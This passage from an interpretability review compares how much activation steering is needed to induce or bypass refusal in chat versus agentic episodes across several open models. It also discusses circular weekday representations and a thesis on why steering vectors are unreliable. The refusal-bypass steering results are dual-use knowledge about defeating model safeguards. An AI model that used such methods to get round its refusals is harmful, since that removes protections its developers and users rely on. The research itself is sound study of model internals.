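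The follow-up used up to 200 requests per model, with steering meant to induce or bypass refusal. In each episode, the model alternates between reasoning and calling dummy tools that return fixed results. Pinto compared the vectors with at least five random vectors of the same length and recomputed the whole context at every turn so stored results from earlier turns couldn't distort the effect. The table gives the strength at which steering reaches half its effect. Strength units differ between models, so only the ratio in the fifth column can be compared across rows. The last column gives the range of T across strengths.

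| Model | Aim | Chat | Episode | Episode / chat | Range of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 | 0.07–1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.91–2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.84–10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | 0.87–2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 0.59–3.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | Not reported |

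In four of the six rows, the episode needs clearly less steering than chat. In Qwen2.5-3B there is no clear difference. Only Llama needs more steering in the episode, but the confidence interval for that result includes zero if strengths above Pinto's validity limit are excluded. In every row with a reported range, T is above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so measuring at only one strength could have made any of these models look more responsive in episodes than in chat, or less.

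Pinto left out two further cases that failed the validity checks, including one in which the fitted curve was misleading. In OLMo-2-7B, steering towards refusal in the episode had close to its full effect at strength 30 but almost none at 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The fitted curve put the half-effect strength 20 units higher in the episode than in chat, but the data crossed the halfway mark at a strength 3.6 units lower than in chat.

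### Why the required strength changes

Pinto tested several simple explanations for the shifts. One is that hidden states are shorter in the episode, at 0.86 to 0.91 times their length in chat, so the same vector is larger relative to them. This would reduce the required strength in every model, but Llama's required strength did not fall, and a 9 to 14% difference in length is too small to explain the 64% drop in Qwen2.5-7B.

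The unsteered states also start at different points along the direction, and in the ablation of tool-call vectors, the result depended on where zero lay. But in Llama, if the different starting points and the difference in length explained the result, the episode should need about 40% less steering. It needs 21% more.

A third possibility, that a vector computed in chat suits chat better, doesn't fully explain the difference in at least one model. When Pinto recomputed that model's vector from episode-format prompts, the episode still needed less steering than chat.

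Both prompts word the request identically, but only the chat prompt contains an instruction about compliance. If this instruction makes the model more willing to comply, it would raise the strength needed to induce refusal in chat and lower the strength needed to bypass refusal. It could then explain part of the drop in the strength needed to induce refusal in Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, but not the drops for bypassing refusal. Pinto planned an experiment that would edit only the format instructions but didn't run it, so we don't know which part of the episode prompt changes the required strength.

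### Stored concepts are not automatically stable

A probe for factuality, a standard example of a stored concept, can reverse within a conversation. The strength needed to steer refusal, a behaviour that models learn in training, can fall by more than half when the prompt format changes. An unstable direction is therefore weak evidence that a concept comes from the prompt. This also weakens the July argument about headings, in which Chen and colleagues took irregular geometry as a sign that tools have no stored direction.

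In the conversation study, the direction behaved differently on questions related to the conversation than on unrelated ones, although both kinds draw on what the model learned in training. A tool-call vector might similarly keep its usual effect on ordinary requests but have a different effect when the conversation gives the model a particular role, such as an assistant that has promised to work without tools. The tool-use studies haven't tested this.

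Pinto's curves also matter for comparing the tool-use results, because Gong and colleagues tested their coding vector at only one strength. They used it on coding prompts and in τ²-Bench, where it switched fewer decisions. The vector may be less effective in long conversations at any strength, or it may only need a larger multiple there. Measuring call rates at several strengths in both settings, as Chen and colleagues did for their own prompts in August, would show which.

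## Whether stored concepts have cleaner geometry

Some concepts stored in a model's weights have cleaner geometry than the spread-out states before tool calls, but many behaviours learned in training look just as irregular. Chen and colleagues took those spread-out states as a sign that the weights hold no direction for tools, which assumes that stored concepts have cleaner geometry. The tool-use studies include almost no like-for-like comparisons with a stored concept.

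### Where linear directions appear and where they don't

Sentiment and truth are among the best-supported cases of linear representation in the survey by Lee and colleagues. Researchers have found linear directions for sentiment in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, and for truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the final layers.

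Some of the survey's counterexamples have a regular structure that isn't a line. Numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral, and so do the chemical elements in Llama 3 70B. Refusal is less clear-cut. Researchers first described it by one direction, but Marshall and colleagues later argued that a direction alone doesn't specify it.

For other stored knowledge, researchers looked for linear structure and didn't find it. Jack Merullo and co-authors tested whether a linear map leads from the hidden state for a subject to the one for a related object:

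h_object = W h_subject + b.

This is a looser requirement than a single direction, because W can be any matrix. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such maps appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. An earlier study found that models learn both relations well, so a model can store a fact without having a linear map to retrieve it. If frequency matters in the same way for tools, web search and Python should be more likely to be encoded linearly than the names of most companies' chief executives.

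A failed search can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes identified discs as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy. The colour of a disc depends on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is. If the model stores each of these as +1 or −1, the colour is their product, which no linear probe can compute. A researcher who tested only for colour would have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

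### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the features that sparse autoencoders found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In one group, the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. The months form another circle.

A two-dimensional feature counts as genuine here only if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they could be two separate features. The weekday circle comes much closer to passing because knowing one coordinate tells you a lot about the other.

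The days of the week can be spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0), so that neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. The last column gives their projections on a single direction, tilted by 12.9 degrees, to show what that direction loses.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Tilted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
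| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.43 |

The first coordinate alone gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, so a model with only that coordinate couldn't determine whether the next day is Wednesday or Monday. The tilted direction gives all seven days different values, but puts them in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. With both coordinates, the model can keep the calendar order and pick out any day linearly, because the dot product with a day's position is 1 for that day and at most 0.62 for any other.

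The mean-difference vector also fails on the circle. Moving to the next day is a rotation, so the seven differences between a day and the next all have the same length but point in different directions. Seven steps from Monday lead back to Monday, so the differences add up to zero and the mean-difference vector for "the next day" is (0, 0). A researcher who checked only whether individual differences line up would get the worst possible result, even though the circle is one of the most regular stored structures anyone has found.

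Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. It is a counterexample only to the claim that every concept is a single direction. Their interventions also suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for arithmetic with days and months.

### Whether the points between the days mean anything

If the circle represented time continuously, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might mean Monday night. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, by fitting a smooth curve through the average states of the seven days and moving the state at the day's name along it in equal steps.

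When they did this at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, the change was smoother, as expected so close to the output. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, but caution that the scores of the weekday names in the output account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

They also looked for something the gaps might represent. Adding a clock time to a sentence moves the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, and phrases such as "very rainy" move it about as far. Steering the state halfway to the next day changes the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length outside the plane of the circle changes it by one to two hours. When a sentence leaves open which of two days it means, the state moves towards the centre of the circle rather than around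 it.

This matters for steering too, because adding half a vector doesn't necessarily produce half the concept. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence from Sheridan Feucht and co-authors that a model can contain a circular representation without using it for the calculation.

Their experiment on ordinary web text is the most relevant to tools. They took nearly 50,000 short excerpts ending in a day of the week and plotted the states in the plane of the circle. The states for any one day were typically 0.65 from their average, where 1 is the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states from each. The typical distance from a day's average fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

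About seven eighths of the scatter, measured by squared distance, came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. A stored concept can therefore look disorderly in raw hidden states even when its own structure is very regular. In July, Chen and colleagues used raw states from markers that followed many different passages, so the same kind of shift could have spread out their tool states.

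### Steering that works backwards

Steering also works better for some stored behaviours than for others. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that how well it works depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model, and that reasonable changes to the prompt make some vectors fail.

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for a geometric explanation of why steering vectors are unreliable. It covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, including political views, willingness to manipulate people and a preference for small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) had already published the core results in a workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

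Each question has two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour. For example, the model may choose between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. Braun runs the question once with each answer already filled in and records the hidden state at the answer token in layer 13. For question i, the difference is

Δᵢ = (state with the matching answer)ᵢ − (state with the other answer)ᵢ,

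and the steering vector s is the average of 250 such differences. Braun then adds s while the model answers 500 new questions, and measures the effect on each one by

e = m(with steering) − m(without steering),

where m is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other one. A negative e means that steering made the behaviour less likely, though not necessarily that the model changed its answer.

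Steering had this reverse effect on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and a vector with no consistent effect would produce 50%. Even for the six behaviours that responded best, the share was 9.5% to 22.5%, depending on the prompts used to compute the vector. The average effect for those six was 2.12 to 3.15 logits, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by 8 to 23. A vector can therefore have a large average effect and still work backwards on a fair number of prompts.

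### What predicts whether steering works

Braun finds that two geometric measures predict which behaviours respond well. One is how closely the individual differences agree with the steering vector:

agreement = average over i of cos(Δᵢ, s).

The other is how well the vector separates the two groups of states. Project every state on the line through the two group averages, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of the projections and σ₊ and σ₋ their standard deviations. Then

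d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2).

If the averages are +1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ both show statistically significant correlations with larger effects and fewer reversals.

Braun also compares the average length of the differences with the length of the steering vector s. The ratio is about 2 for the behaviours that respond best and above 4 for those that respond worst. This ratio gives a rough estimate of agreement, because the average projection of the differences on s equals the length of s. If the differences have similar lengths, as they do here, agreement is about 1 divided by the ratio, which is about 0.5 for the best behaviours and less than 0.25 for the worst.

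Even the best of these behaviours are far from having a clean direction. Wu and colleagues' study of tool choice found corresponding cosines of 0.46 to 0.86 at the layers where patching had a clear effect. The models and prompts differ too much to rank the two kinds of behaviour, but these figures provide no evidence that choosing a tool has messier geometry than stored behaviours do.

Braun concludes that behaviours with low agreement probably have non-linear representations that a single vector can't capture. Low agreement could also come from the answer letters, which differ between the two states in a pair. If the matching answer is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the other half, the letter's effect cancels out in the steering vector but still lowers the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and that vector. A perfectly linear behaviour can therefore have low agreement.

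A stronger signal for the behaviour would raise agreement without making its representation more linear. Suppose the letter always adds a component of length 3, perpendicular to the behaviour's own. If the behaviour's component grew from 0.77 to 1.73, agreement would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, but the differences would become only about 12% longer. This fits Braun's finding that the differences have broadly similar lengths for all behaviours but are somewhat longer for those that respond well. Tan and colleagues also found that irrelevant biases affect how well steering works on individual prompts, including, according to Braun, a preference for particular answer tokens.

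Braun also trained classifiers to separate the two groups. The classifiers found directions along which the groups overlap little or not at all, even for behaviours that respond badly. This doesn't show that those behaviours have a hidden linear direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same states used for training. With 1,000 states in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

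### Higher agreement without better steering

Braun also tried to get better vectors by changing the prompts used to compute them, testing seven versions including the original. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some left out the filled-in answer.

The instructions and examples made the individual differences agree much more closely. When the prompts had an instruction but no filled-in answer, a vector computed from ten pairs was almost the same as one computed from 500 (cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours). But steering didn't become more reliable. The share of reversals stayed between 29% and 43% across the seven versions, and no version was consistently better than the others.

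This is probably because the instructions add a constant to every difference. If every prompt in one group includes an instruction to prefer immediate rewards and every prompt in the other includes an instruction not to, the two instructions push all the differences in a similar direction, whatever the question. Agreement then partly measures how uniform the prompts are. The vectors from different versions also differed quite a lot, with cosines between them from 0.07 to 0.86, although all the versions aimed at the same behaviours.

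Braun takes the similar results as evidence that unreliable steering comes from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts won't fix it. But Braun tested every vector on questions in the original format, which may have disadvantaged vectors from the other versions. The thesis also covers only one model, and Braun acknowledges that the link between geometry and steering is a correlation.

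### The missing comparison

To show that the geometry is irregular because the tools are not stored in the weights, we would need to measure a stored concept and a prompt-triggered behaviour in the same way in the same model. None of these studies does this with the measures that predict steering. The July study and Braun's thesis differ in almost every respect that affects the result.

| | July study of headings | Braun's thesis |
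|---|---|---|
| What they compare with the vector | Raw hidden states | Differences between paired states |
| Samples per vector | At most 20 transcripts for Code | 250 pairs |
| Token | Heading marker, before the choice | Answer token, after the choice |
| Layer | 45–60% of the way through | 13 of 32 |
| Models | Mistral and Llama 3.1 | Llama 2-7B-Chat |

The number of samples alone can greatly change how well the differences seem to agree with their average. If n differences of equal length are unrelated, each still has a cosine of about 1/√n with their average, because it is part of that average. This cosine is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.22 for 20, and the latter is close to the agreement of Braun's least responsive behaviours. Averaging the cosines between the differences themselves avoids the problem, because that average is about zero when the differences are unrelated.

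Two earlier results come closer to a matched comparison. Wu and colleagues found that vectors for different tools are about as similar to each other as vectors for different ordinary subjects, but both similarities mostly reflect the shared prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues studied scrambled weekdays, which allows a comparison between a stored order and a new one in the same hidden states, but these orders are relations between words, not decisions such as whether to call a tool.

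Without a matched comparison, irregular geometry is weak evidence about whether a behaviour is stored in the weights. If it appeared in every behaviour that isn't stored and in half of those that are, finding it would only double the odds that a behaviour isn't stored. The share among stored behaviours may be higher than half, given how loosely Braun's 36 behaviours fit their vectors.

A direct test would change only whether the model knew the tool from training. Researchers could compare calls to Python with calls to an invented function, using descriptions of similar length and the same format, layer and number of pairs. They could do the same for an ordinary concept by comparing a familiar word with an invented one that the prompt defines. Lower agreement and d′ for the invented item in both cases would support the explanation that Chen and colleagues proposed in July. If Python calls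 looked as irregular as calls to the invented function, the cause would more likely be the format or the method used to measure the geometry.
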